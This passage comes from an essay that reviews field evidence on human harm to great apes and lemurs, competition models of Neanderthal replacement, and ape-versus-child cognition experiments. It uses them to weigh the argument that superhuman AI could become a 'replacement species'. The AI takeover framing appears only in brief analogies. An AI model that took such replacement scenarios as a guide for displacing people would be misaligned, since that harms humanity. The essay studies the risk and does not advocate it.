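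On Sumatra, differences in forest loss statistically account for 76% of the differences in how orangutan populations changed. PanEco's *New study reveals* restates this as the much stronger claim that forest loss accounts for 76% of the population change. Figures in the same summary give a reason to doubt that claim, since the orangutans' range lost 4.6% of its forest between 2011 and 2023 while their population fell by 19.5%. Losing a small but rich patch of forest can do disproportionate harm, so the gap doesn't prove that people killing orangutans caused the rest of the decline. But Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026) reports that several populations shrank far more than forest loss could explain.

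Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans, about half of those on the island, in the 16 years after 1999. Smithsonian Magazine's *Borneo's orangutan population plummeted* reports declines of up to 75% where people had cleared the forest and around 50% where most of it was still standing, so clearance can't explain the whole loss. South China Morning Post's *Borneo's orangutan population plunged by 100,000 since 1999, new study finds* mentions growing numbers of fatal conflicts with people.

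In central Africa, the main danger to great apes in standing forest is hunting for meat. Killing them is illegal in every country where they live, but people do it anyway, and roads help hunters reach them. In a model by Strindberg and colleagues, the best predictor of gorilla density was whether a site had guards. Gorillas were scarcer near roads at sites without guards, but more common near roads at sites with them. The best predictor of chimpanzee density was whether local people eat chimpanzees, and both apes were more common where a taboo protected them.

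Governments may have posted guards where gorillas were already plentiful, in which case the model overestimates the benefit of guards. Logging concessions are a useful check on this because companies choose them for timber. About a fifth of the region's western lowland gorillas live in concessions with environmental certification and guards, at some of the highest densities found anywhere, so gorillas can evidently survive in forests that people log.

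Apes are vulnerable to hunting because they breed so slowly. A female orangutan has a baby only about once every seven or eight years, so a few deaths a year can wipe out a forest's orangutans, even if none of the hunters wants them to disappear.

Disease can kill primates without any human intent. A single Ebola outbreak killed about 5,000 gorillas in the Republic of Congo, according to a 2006 *Science* paper cited in *More gorillas and chimpanzees living in Central Africa's forests than thought* (Cannon, 2018). Both gorillas and chimpanzees were scarcer in places that had a suspected outbreak in the previous 20 years. People didn't bring the virus, and the gorillas' lower intelligence had nothing to do with their deaths. But people do carry other infections into the forest. Ugandan officials rank human disease among the biggest threats to mountain gorillas, yet the tourists who might infect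 the animals also pay for their protection.

Trade differs from the other causes because the buyer wants the animal itself. *A Framework to Analyze Primate Species Vulnerability to Trade in Urban Markets* (2025) lists biomedical research, pets, traditional medicine and ornaments among the uses. The long-tailed macaque, a Southeast Asian monkey that laboratories use heavily, is a reason not to rely on Butler's expectation that people's usefulness would protect them from machines. Mongabay's *US declines to protect endangered monkeys used in medical research* (2026) reports that the macaque's numbers fell by at least half over 30 years and that the US Fish and Wildlife Service has twice declined to consider protecting it under the Endangered Species Act. Usefulness protects an animal when someone has a reason to keep its population going, and a trapper who catches wild monkeys for sale may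 not have one.

Most of the harm humans do to other primates is displacement, a side effect of wanting land or food. Even hunters, who intend to kill individual apes, do it for food and don't care whether the species survives.

### Macaques and mountain gorillas

Some primates live well alongside people. The rhesus macaque eats almost anything and is common in the cities of northern India. In China, where most primates are in trouble, only four species have populations above 10,000, and three of them are macaques, including the rhesus, according to *Extant primates and development of primatology in China*. *Integrating culture into primate conservation* (2025) notes that primates on farmland can have more food than before, and their numbers are often steadier than average or even growing. They also face more disease and conflict with people.

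Rhesus macaques are far less capable than humans at planning and invention, but they do well around people because they can eat crops and discarded food. Greater bamboo lemurs eat almost nothing except bamboo, so they can't switch to those foods when the bamboo is gone. How a primate fares near people depends partly on what it needs.

However, people can easily overestimate how well macaques are doing. According to Aarhus University, people in Southeast Asia generally thought long-tailed macaques were overabundant until the research behind the 2022 Red List update found the opposite. Monkeys that gather around temples and rubbish dumps are easy to see, so a few crowded sites can hide a decline everywhere else.

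Mountain gorillas, a different kind of exception, have a narrow range and breed slowly, and by the 1980s fewer than 620 were left. Since then governments and charities have paid for guards and vets and coordinated their work across three countries. Communities near the parks receive a share of what tourists spend, which gives them a reason to tolerate the gorillas. In 2018 the IUCN reclassified mountain gorillas from Critically Endangered to Endangered.

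Some of the increase may come from better counting. The Bwindi total rose from 400 in 2011 to at least 459 in 2018, partly because researchers searched more thoroughly. *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*, in The Conversation, explains that each full sweep of the forest missed more than half of the groups and solitary gorillas, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean the population grew. The long rise since the 1980s is harder to explain by counting alone, because these gorillas are now watched much more closely and unprotected gorillas have fared badly over the same years.

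Grauer's gorillas live in eastern Congo, where armed conflict and mining have made protection difficult. Most of their populations have collapsed, but those in two community-managed areas have stayed roughly stable despite the fighting.

According to Senckenberg, the assessors expected that if conservation stopped, Grauer's gorillas would decline rapidly and mountain gorillas would lose their recent gains. These are expert opinions about situations nobody has observed, but if they are right, people dominate the growing mountain gorilla population as much as the shrinking Grauer's population. This doesn't show whether an AI would have a similar reason to protect people.

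### The giant lemurs and the giant ape

People probably wiped out some other primates, and the best evidence comes from Madagascar. At least 17 species of lemur have disappeared from the island, all of them heavier than any lemur alive today. The largest, *Archaeoindris*, weighed about as much as a male gorilla.

Burney and colleagues published a chronology of Madagascar in 2004, using 278 dates from bones, sediments and archaeological sites. Their earliest sign of people was a lemur bone about 2,300 years old with marks from human tools. Between about 230 and 410 CE, the spores of a fungus that grows on the dung of large animals declined sharply, which suggests that the animals had become scarce. Charcoal from fires increased across the island over the following thousand years. A few giant lemurs survived until roughly 500 years ago.

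People and giant lemurs therefore shared the island for well over a thousand years, and possibly far longer. In 2018 Hansford and colleagues described what look like cut marks on elephant bird bones more than 10,000 years old. Other archaeologists doubt that people made them and date the first settlement to within roughly the past 1,500 years. If the early date is right, the arrival of people can't by itself explain the extinctions. Godfrey and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the extinctions came when the islanders turned from hunting and foraging to herding and farming, which brought more people, more cattle and more fires.

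The main rival explanation is drought. In 2010, Virah-Sawmy and colleagues argued from pollen and sediment on the southeast coast that a dry period about a thousand years ago had helped to shrink the forests. Burns and colleagues then examined stalagmites from a cave in the northwest, whose chemistry records both vegetation and rainfall. They found that forest gave way to grassland within about a century, around 890 CE, while rainfall stayed much the same. In 2020, Li and colleagues added an 8,000-year rainfall record from the island of Rodrigues, far to the east, and concluded that Madagascar's large animals had already survived droughts at least as bad. Drying may have hurt the last giant lemurs in some regions, but it poorly explains the loss of so many species across the island unless people were also involved.

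Humans probably did not cause the extinction of *Gigantopithecus*, the largest known ape. It lived in southern China, may have stood three metres tall, and is known almost entirely from teeth and a few jaws. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Zhang, Westaway and colleagues dated material from 22 caves and placed its extinction between 295,000 and 215,000 years ago. Over the preceding few hundred thousand years, the climate had become more seasonal and the forest more open. Chemical traces and wear in the teeth suggest that *Gigantopithecus* resorted to poorer food and became increasingly stressed, while orangutans in the same region adapted better.

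*Homo sapiens* had barely appeared in Africa by then and had not reached southern China. Earlier hominins did live in China, but the change in the ape's forest and diet explains its extinction without them. The extinction of an ape species is therefore not necessarily evidence of what more intelligent species do to others.

### Late damage

The oldest fossils that researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. For most of the time since then, the human population was fairly small and lived by hunting and foraging.

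| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| About 300,000 | Earliest known *Homo sapiens* |
| 295,000–215,000 | *Gigantopithecus* dies out |
| At least 100,000 | People begin to alter their surroundings significantly |
| About 12,000 | Farming begins |
| About 2,000–500 | Madagascar's giant lemurs decline and disappear |
| About 75 | Human impact on land accelerates sharply |
| Past 45 | Most of the ape losses that biologists have measured |

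People have farmed for only the last 4% of our species' history, and the ape declines in this section happened within a single human lifetime. This pattern partly reflects gaps in the record, since there are no ape counts from the Stone Age. Orangutans once lived across much of mainland Southeast Asia and southern China, and hunters may have helped wipe them out there long before plantations existed. Neanderthals also vanished well before farming. Still, gorillas and chimpanzees had shared a continent with *Homo sapiens* for 300,000 years, and hundreds of thousands of them were living in central Africa when modern surveys began.

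The timing suggests that greater capability was not enough by itself to cause the harm to other primates. If the earliest members of our species were roughly as intelligent as people today, which fossils alone can't establish, the capability gap existed long before most of the harm. Farming, firearms, roads and a population of eight billion came later. Capability surely helped produce them, since gorillas could not have invented rifles, but the field record doesn't show how much came from individual intelligence and how much from what people accumulated over generations.

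A gorilla's chances of survival near a guarded road are very different from its chances near an unguarded one, even though the humans in both places are equally intelligent.

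## Models of how one human species replaced another

The encounter between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* is the closest known case to a meeting between two technological minds. Unlike gorillas, Neanderthals came close to human technology. They made stone tools, used fire and hunted large animals for hundreds of thousands of years, then disappeared within a few thousand years of the main arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Europe.

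The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, warns that superhuman AI would be a second intelligent species on Earth and, if development continued, "a replacement species". He writes that it might treat people well, but the future would belong to it. The Neanderthals are the obvious precedent for such a replacement. Sahlins and Osborne (2026), in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, describe how theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of the society that produces them, so fear of AI could distort these theories too.

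The case supports the second species argument only if *Homo sapiens* prevailed through greater capability. Bones and stone tools have not settled whether it did, so researchers build mathematical models to find out which causes would have been enough for one species to replace the other.

### Contact, and the migrations that failed

*Homo sapiens* reached Europe about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals were gone within about 5,000 years, according to Stanford University (2016). Estimates of the overlap rise to 10,000–15,000 years if they include the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean region through which people left Africa.

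The last Neanderthals may have survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* points out that *Homo sapiens* had not colonised the region before then, so a late survival there would suggest that Neanderthals lasted longest where they had no competition. But archaeologists dispute the late dates. Some think that modern carbon contaminated the samples, and that even the youngest Neanderthal sites are 41,000 to 42,000 years old.

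Modern humans and Neanderthals had children together, mainly between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. In Touch with Science's *The eastern Mediterranean may hold clues to where humans and Neanderthals interbred* (2026) reports that maps of Ice Age habitats suggest they most likely met in the Levant and Iberia. People whose ancestry is mostly from outside Africa still carry a small percentage of Neanderthal DNA. Evidence of fighting is much harder to find, and *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* calls proposals of direct confrontation unsubstantiated.

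*Homo sapiens* had also met Neanderthals long before this. Our species was living in the Levant at least 120,000 years ago, and Neanderthal genomes contain traces of interbreeding from as early as 200,000 to 250,000 years ago. These early migrants left no lasting population outside Africa. Either they lacked whatever later allowed *Homo sapiens* to replace the Neanderthals, or it was not enough for them.

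### The competition equations

Most models of the replacement build on two equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed independently about a century ago. Hokkaido University's *interspecific competition between two species* writes them as follows:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N is the size of each population, and r is how fast it grows when it has plenty of room. K is its carrying capacity, the number the region could support without the other population. The overlap coefficient α₂₁ measures how much room one member of population 1 takes from population 2, compared with one more member of population 2. It is 1 if the two populations compete for exactly the same resources and 0 if they don't compete at all.

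Suppose that population 1 has filled the region, so that N₁ equals K₁. A few members of population 2 can then increase only if K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. In the opposite situation, a few members of population 1 can increase only if K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂. Population 1 therefore excludes population 2 when

K₁ > α₁₂K₂ and K₂ < α₂₁K₁.

If each population can increase when it is rare, both persist. If neither can, the one with a large enough head start wins.

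For example, let the stronger population have a carrying capacity of 1,000 and the weaker one 900, with full overlap and a growth rate of 1% a year. Once the stronger population is near its limit, the weaker one changes each year by about

0.01 × (900 − 1,000) / 900 ≈ −0.11%.

At this rate the population halves about every 620 years and falls to a thousandth of its size in roughly 6,200 years. Someone who lived for 50 years would see it shrink by about 5%, which would be hard to notice without a census. The example involves no attacks, so it is a case of pure displacement.

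The outcome changes if the two populations need partly different things. The table keeps the same carrying capacities and varies the overlap, which is equal in both directions.

| Overlap | Stronger population in the long run | Weaker population in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 733 | 533 |
| 0.8 | 778 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

The stronger population has the same advantage in every row, but the weaker one dies out only when the overlap reaches 0.9. At lower overlaps it shrinks but survives. In a classroom example from the University of Houston's *Lecture 12*, where the overlap is 0.7, a species that could number 590 alone survives beside a competitor at 100, which is 83% fewer.

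According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that occupy exactly the same niche cannot coexist over the long term. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* notes that competitors can coexist if resources and ways of living are in the right balance. The Neanderthal niche probably overlapped heavily with that of *Homo sapiens*. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined data from archaeological sites with simulations of the Ice Age climate and found that the two groups exploited similar niches. If the overlap had been complete and the carrying capacities exactly equal, the equations would give neither group an advantage, and chance would determine which survived.

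### How small an advantage is enough

In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, Flores gave the two species the same birth rate but gave *Homo sapiens* a slightly lower death rate. In this model, the ratio of Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens* shrinks exponentially. Assuming that replacement took 5,000 to 10,000 years and that individuals lived 30 to 40 years, Flores calculated that a death rate between 0.3% and 0.8% lower would have been enough.

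That is somewhat too small, because Flores counts the replacement as complete when the ratio has fallen to about 37% of its starting value. For the ratio to fall a thousandfold in the same time, the death rate would have to be about 2% to 5.5% lower. An archaeologist would still struggle to detect a difference that small in a few hundred skeletons.

Small advantages also usually prevail when a model includes luck. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, simulated a line of 100 bands, half of them Neanderthal. When a band at the border died out, the bands on either side competed for its place. If each species won half of these contests, either was equally likely to take over the whole line. By the standard formula for this kind of random walk, a species that wins 51% of the contests takes over about 88% of the time, and one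 that wins 52% does so about 98% of the time.

The advantage in these models is fitness, which means leaving more descendants. Shultz and colleagues stress that this advantage need not be cognitive, so Neanderthals could have had equal or more sophisticated minds and still have been replaced. Chu, an economist at the University of Macau, reached a similar result with a model of hunter-gatherer economies in which the less fertile population eventually dies out, while the more fertile one and a hybrid population survive.

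In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) asked whether a difference in culture could let one human species replace another even if the two were equally intelligent. They added a culture level to the competition equations and let it interact with population size. A more culturally advanced group became more dominant, and its dominance increased its cultural lead. This feedback could allow a small incoming population of *Homo sapiens* to exclude a larger Neanderthal one. Exclusion was more likely if populations grew faster than culture changed, or if the strength of competition depended on the cultural gap.

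The model leaves open why the Neanderthals didn't copy the newcomers' technology once they saw that it worked. Copying would have narrowed the gap and weakened the feedback.

Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* migrating, competing and interbreeding as temperatures and vegetation changed. In the model, the period's abrupt climate swings mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction overall. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

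Timmermann's "considerably better" does not necessarily contradict the tiny advantages in the other models, because Timmermann measured an advantage in getting food on a particular simulated landscape, whereas Flores measured an overall difference in death rates. A large lead in one skill might make only a small difference to survival, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

If these models are roughly right, a rival can displace another population with a small but lasting advantage, as long as the two need enough of the same things. The advantage does not have to be as large as the one humans have over gorillas.

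### Replacement without any advantage

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, gave neither species an advantage. At each step of their simulation, a randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band from the same region replaces it, regardless of species. Occasionally, a band of *Homo sapiens* from Africa tries to settle in Europe.

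If bands of *Homo sapiens* keep arriving in Europe and no Neanderthals migrate the other way, the Neanderthals are certain to die out eventually. New arrivals can re-establish *Homo sapiens* each time it dies out in Europe, but the Neanderthals can't come back once they are gone.

Migration in both directions still favours the larger population. If bands of both species are equally likely to migrate, the ratio of the two species' chances of taking over is close to the square of the ratio of their populations, so a species with twice the population is nearly four times as likely to take over. Kolodny and Feldman thought the African population was larger, citing genetic and archaeological estimates.

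They also checked whether chance could have led one species to replace the other within 12,000 years, the time they assumed the two had coexisted. With 5,000 people in Europe living in bands of 50, it could have, as long as each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years.

Kolodny and Feldman argue that in small populations luck can outweigh a real advantage of 0.01%, and perhaps one as large as 1%. They don't claim that the two species were identical. Their argument is easier to reconcile with the simulations by Shultz and colleagues than it first appears, because a species that wins 51 contests for every 49 it loses has an advantage of about 4%, which is too large for luck to dominate.

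Shultz and colleagues nevertheless argue that chance is a poor explanation of what happened. In their simulation, chance alone could replace one species with the other in 10,000 years only if bands lasted an average of four years, which is too short for a child to grow up. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the shape of the simulated map. Shultz and colleagues arranged 100 bands in single file, which makes it slow for either species to spread along the whole line. Kolodny and Feldman used chains of 10 to 50 places in the version of their model where only neighbours could fill an empty territory. In that version, over 12,000 years, each territory changed hands a median of 28 times with 100 bands, or once every 430 years, and 694 times with 500 bands, or once every 17 years.

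The objection about migration is harder to answer. Nobody has found Neanderthal fossils or tools in Africa, and Shultz and colleagues ask why *Homo sapiens* could settle in Neanderthal territory if Neanderthals could not do the reverse. They suspect that one-way migration amounts to a fitness advantage. They also note that *Homo sapiens* replaced three groups of archaic humans: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and others in Africa. With even odds each time, the chance of replacing all three would be 12.5%. But the odds would not have been even if *Homo sapiens* had greater numbers each time, so the three replacements support the objection less strongly than the absence of Neanderthals from Africa does.

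The failed early migrations fit the chance explanation fairly well. Without any advantage, the descendants of one band that settles among 500 others have about a 1 in 500 chance of taking over. But newcomers with a modest advantage would also usually die out while they were few. Better evidence for chance would be a period when *Homo sapiens* became common outside Africa and then declined, which a strong advantage should have prevented. Kolodny and Feldman see a hint of this in the early interbreeding, since a few chance encounters would rarely leave detectable DNA. Shultz and colleagues reply that the advantage may not have developed until later.

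Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the encounter between the two species could have caused the burst of new tools and art in Europe at about the time of the replacement, as both faced new competitors and new ideas. The burst might otherwise be taken as evidence that *Homo sapiens* had superior minds. Before the replacement, the two species' tools in the Levant were indistinguishable. The full set of new tools and art did not appear in Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years later, so *Homo sapiens* seems to have spread across much of the world without it.

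The closest AI counterpart to the flow of migrants would be a steady supply of new systems, as companies replace any that fail. That supply could matter as much as a lead in capability, although people, unlike the Neanderthals, can limit it.

### Small numbers and shared children

Neanderthals might have died out even if nobody had competed with them. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled three dangers to any small population: inbreeding, problems caused by low numbers (such as difficulty finding a mate), and random fluctuations in births and deaths. They concluded that these dangers might have been enough to cause their extinction even if Neanderthals had been identical to *Homo sapiens* in cognitive, social and cultural traits.

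New DNA evidence makes inbreeding less likely as a general cause of Neanderthal extinction. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports on a study of 27 Neanderthals who lived in what are now Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. The researchers found almost no mating between close relatives, including first cousins.

Late Neanderthals did have little genetic variety, because most of them descended from an expansion that began in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, according to *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*. But a population with few founders can be genetically uniform even if cousins don't have children together. We also learn little from the Belgian and French group about the other two dangers, or about Neanderthals elsewhere. The timing is a bigger problem for an explanation without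 competition. Neanderthals had survived several hundred thousand years of Ice Age climate, and it would be quite a coincidence if they had died out for unrelated reasons just as *Homo sapiens* arrived.

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, proposed a gentler ending, in which small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities and had children with them. If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the community each time, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after j rounds of immigration is

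(1 − χ)^j.

If newcomers make up 2% of the population once a century, the original population's genetic share halves about every 3,400 years and falls to 0.5% after about 26,000. Amadei and colleagues found that newcomers arriving every 50 to 150 years, and making up between 0.8% and 8% of the population each time, would almost completely replace the original population's genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. Neither species needs any advantage, but *Homo sapiens* must have a much larger population to supply the newcomers.

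The model implies that the last Neanderthals should have had mostly *Homo sapiens* ancestry. But a Neanderthal who lived in Croatia about 40,000 years ago had only about 2% *Homo sapiens* ancestry, less than one who lived in Siberia some 80,000 years earlier. Amadei and colleagues suggest that the late remains come from isolated groups that few newcomers had reached. That is possible, but the main period of interbreeding was also shorter than the model requires, at only about 7,000 years. Dilution was probably only one cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. It is also the least relevant to AI, since people and software cannot have children together.

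### Climate and connections

Several recent models take geography into account. Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, mapped the areas that best suited Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* in warmer and colder phases. Good habitat remained for both species throughout, so the researchers concluded that the evidence does not point to climate stress alone as the cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. But the best areas for Neanderthals were less well connected than those for *Homo sapiens*. Burke told ScienceAlert that such networks "act as a safety net", because groups can share news of animal migrations, form partnerships and use one another's territory in a crisis.

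According to ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026), a study led by the University of Cantabria also found that connections between groups helped them survive environmental change. The study concluded that the expansion of *Homo sapiens* contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

*What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (Anthropology.net, 2026) describes a model that follows individual bands across Ice Age Europe. The Neanderthals died out in at least 82% of the runs, but climate rarely drove them extinct unless the incoming population of *Homo sapiens* grew large. Iberia may have been different. Archaeology Magazine reports that in most runs of a University of Cologne model of the peninsula, the two populations never met, and that the Neanderthals there were highly sensitive to swings between cold and warm.

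The findings about connections don't clearly support or count against a difference in capability. Keeping up ties with distant groups takes planning and communication, so *Homo sapiens* may have had better networks because of better minds. But a species that happened to live in better-connected country would have had more contact between its groups even if it was no more intelligent than the Neanderthals.

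## What experiments say made humans powerful

Fossils cannot show whether *Homo sapiens* outlasted the Neanderthals through better minds or luckier geography, but psychologists can give living apes the same tests as people. If small changes in the brain are the ultimate cause of human power, as Bostrom thought, a machine with a better mind might gain power in the same way. But humans may owe their power mainly to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations until no individual could invent them alone. In that case, a better mind might achieve very little by itself.

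### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested two explanations of how human thinking came to differ from that of other apes. Under the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain improves every kind of thinking, so young children should beat apes at everything by a similar margin. Under the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from other people and use them to acquire most of their other abilities. In that case, children too young for school should beat apes on social tasks but only match them on physical ones.

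The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, most of them in sanctuaries, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant attempted 16 tasks over several days. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives scores overall and for some of the individual tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
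|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a hidden reward as it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

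Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. The gap was by far the widest in copying a demonstrated solution. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural hypothesis, but noted that the children also did better on the three physical tasks that required them to understand a cause before acting. The distinctive human skill could therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, which would be a broader mental advantage than a talent for learning from others.

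The participants' ages limit what the tie can show. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. Human adults are better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and the experiment can't show how much of that advantage comes from culture and how much from a maturing brain.

Some researchers also doubt that such comparisons are fair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists studies in which experimenters tested apes, but not children, in cages, so the setting could explain some of the difference. In the 2007 experiment, children and some apes sat behind a plastic window, other apes sat behind mesh, and only the children had a parent with them. But Herrmann and colleagues point out that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, and that an ape's boldness did not predict its social score. The apes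 also did well on gesturing, which suggests that they were willing to deal with a human.

Species with much smaller brains than apes do surprisingly well on the same tests. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for ravens. Either the tests are too coarse to detect the advantages of a larger ape brain, or the extra brain adds little on tasks like these.

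### A puzzle box and a memory champion

Cumulative culture requires people to learn solutions from others and then build on them. Lewis Dean and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a three-stage puzzle box in which each stage gave a better reward than the last. Solving a later stage required solving the earlier ones, so a group could make progress by sharing its discoveries.

The researchers gave groups of chimpanzees 30 hours with the box. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage, and four others got as far as the second. Capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and none reached the last stage. Groups of up to five children aged three and four had two and a half hours, yet at least two children solved the whole box in five of the eight groups.

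The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Those who received more of this help tended to get further. Dean and colleagues saw no comparable teaching or sharing among the chimpanzees. The help may not have caused the children's success, since a keen child might both attract more help and do better anyway. The children could also talk, so it is hard to separate the effect of cooperation from that of language, though language is itself one of the abilities human culture depends on.

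In a well-known 2007 experiment, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at a memory task. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a touchscreen, covered them with white squares, and rewarded anyone who touched the squares in numerical order. When the numerals appeared for only about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and the students about 40%.

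Ayumu had years of practice that the students lacked. Silberberg and Kearns trained two people on the task in 2009, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson reported similar success with trained students a year later. The memory result is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans, but it suggests that people have no great advantage in this kind of memory. Humans also had to teach Ayumu the order of the numerals, and no chimpanzee has ever invented numerals.

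### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count a brain's neurons by dissolving the tissue into an even suspension and counting cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009, she and her colleagues used it to estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer heavily involved in planning and reasoning. A chimpanzee has roughly 28 billion neurons, with 6 or 7 billion in the cortex, and a gorilla has about 33 billion, with 9 billion there. The ape figures are rougher because they come largely from rules about how neuron numbers grow with brain size in primates.

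Humans have two or three times as many cortical neurons as other great apes, a modest difference compared with the gap in power. Neuron counts also predict power poorly across a wider range of animals. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, though nearly all are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Long-finned pilot whales have around 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number, but they have no hands and can't make fire.

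### Do apes have cumulative culture?

Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, write that researchers now largely agree that apes have some kind of culture. Neighbouring groups of apes behave differently in ways that genes and surroundings don't fully explain, and experiments have shown that apes learn from one another. Researchers still disagree about what kind of culture apes have. According to Kalan, who studies wild apes, and Tennie, who studies captive ones, researchers who study wild apes tend to look for similarities to human culture, while those who study captive apes tend to look for differences.

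Tennie has long argued that chimpanzees could reinvent most of their habits on their own. Seeing others use a tool may prompt a chimpanzee to try it, but on this view each animal works out the technique for itself, so techniques can't build up beyond what one chimpanzee could discover. A critical test is whether chimpanzees can learn something from others that they can't work out alone.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, ran that test at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the trick over the next three months. Chimpanzees can evidently preserve an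 invention beyond their own reach, but in this case the invention came from humans. Bumblebees passed a similar test the same year, so this ability alone does not bring a species anywhere near human culture.

In a second study from 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues looked for accumulation in the wild by comparing genetic links between chimpanzee populations across Africa with the tools each population uses. Populations that had exchanged migrants were more likely to share the most complex toolsets, which suggests that migrating females carried techniques between groups. The evidence is indirect, since nobody watched the techniques spread or become more complex.

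Researchers still disagree about what apes lack. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) finds little evidence that apes explicitly teach, since adults mostly just let the young watch them. Kalan and Tennie count some cases as teaching because the adult ends up worse off, for example by giving up a tool. According to *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025), humans differ from other primates mainly in how they copy and in how often and how quickly they invent and spread new behaviour.

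Even a small difference in copying could matter a great deal. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post by Ngo, cites work by Lewis and Laland on how long a skill survives as each learner copies the last. If each learner succeeds with probability p, the average number of successful copies before the first failure is

p / (1 − p).

A skill lasts for 9 copies at 90% copying accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A species that copied slightly better than chimpanzees could therefore keep its inventions many times longer and have far more chances to improve them.

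### Group size, lost explorers and Tasmania

If culture explains human power, that power should depend on both how many people share the culture and how well each of them learns. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a computer game in which players built arrowheads and fishing nets after seeing a demonstration of each. The players worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could see one another's results. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

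In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had ten successive generations of students learn to recreate a picture with image-editing software. Some students could learn from five people in the previous generation and others from only one. In the last generation, the least skilled student with five teachers outperformed the most skilled student with one. In a second experiment, the first generation learned difficult climbing knots from experts. Both groups lost skill as they passed the knots on, but the group with five teachers lost less.

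A larger group doesn't always help. Nicolas Fay and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2019 in which 543 people made paper planes. Flight distances improved over the generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four, apparently because people found it hard to combine several designs.

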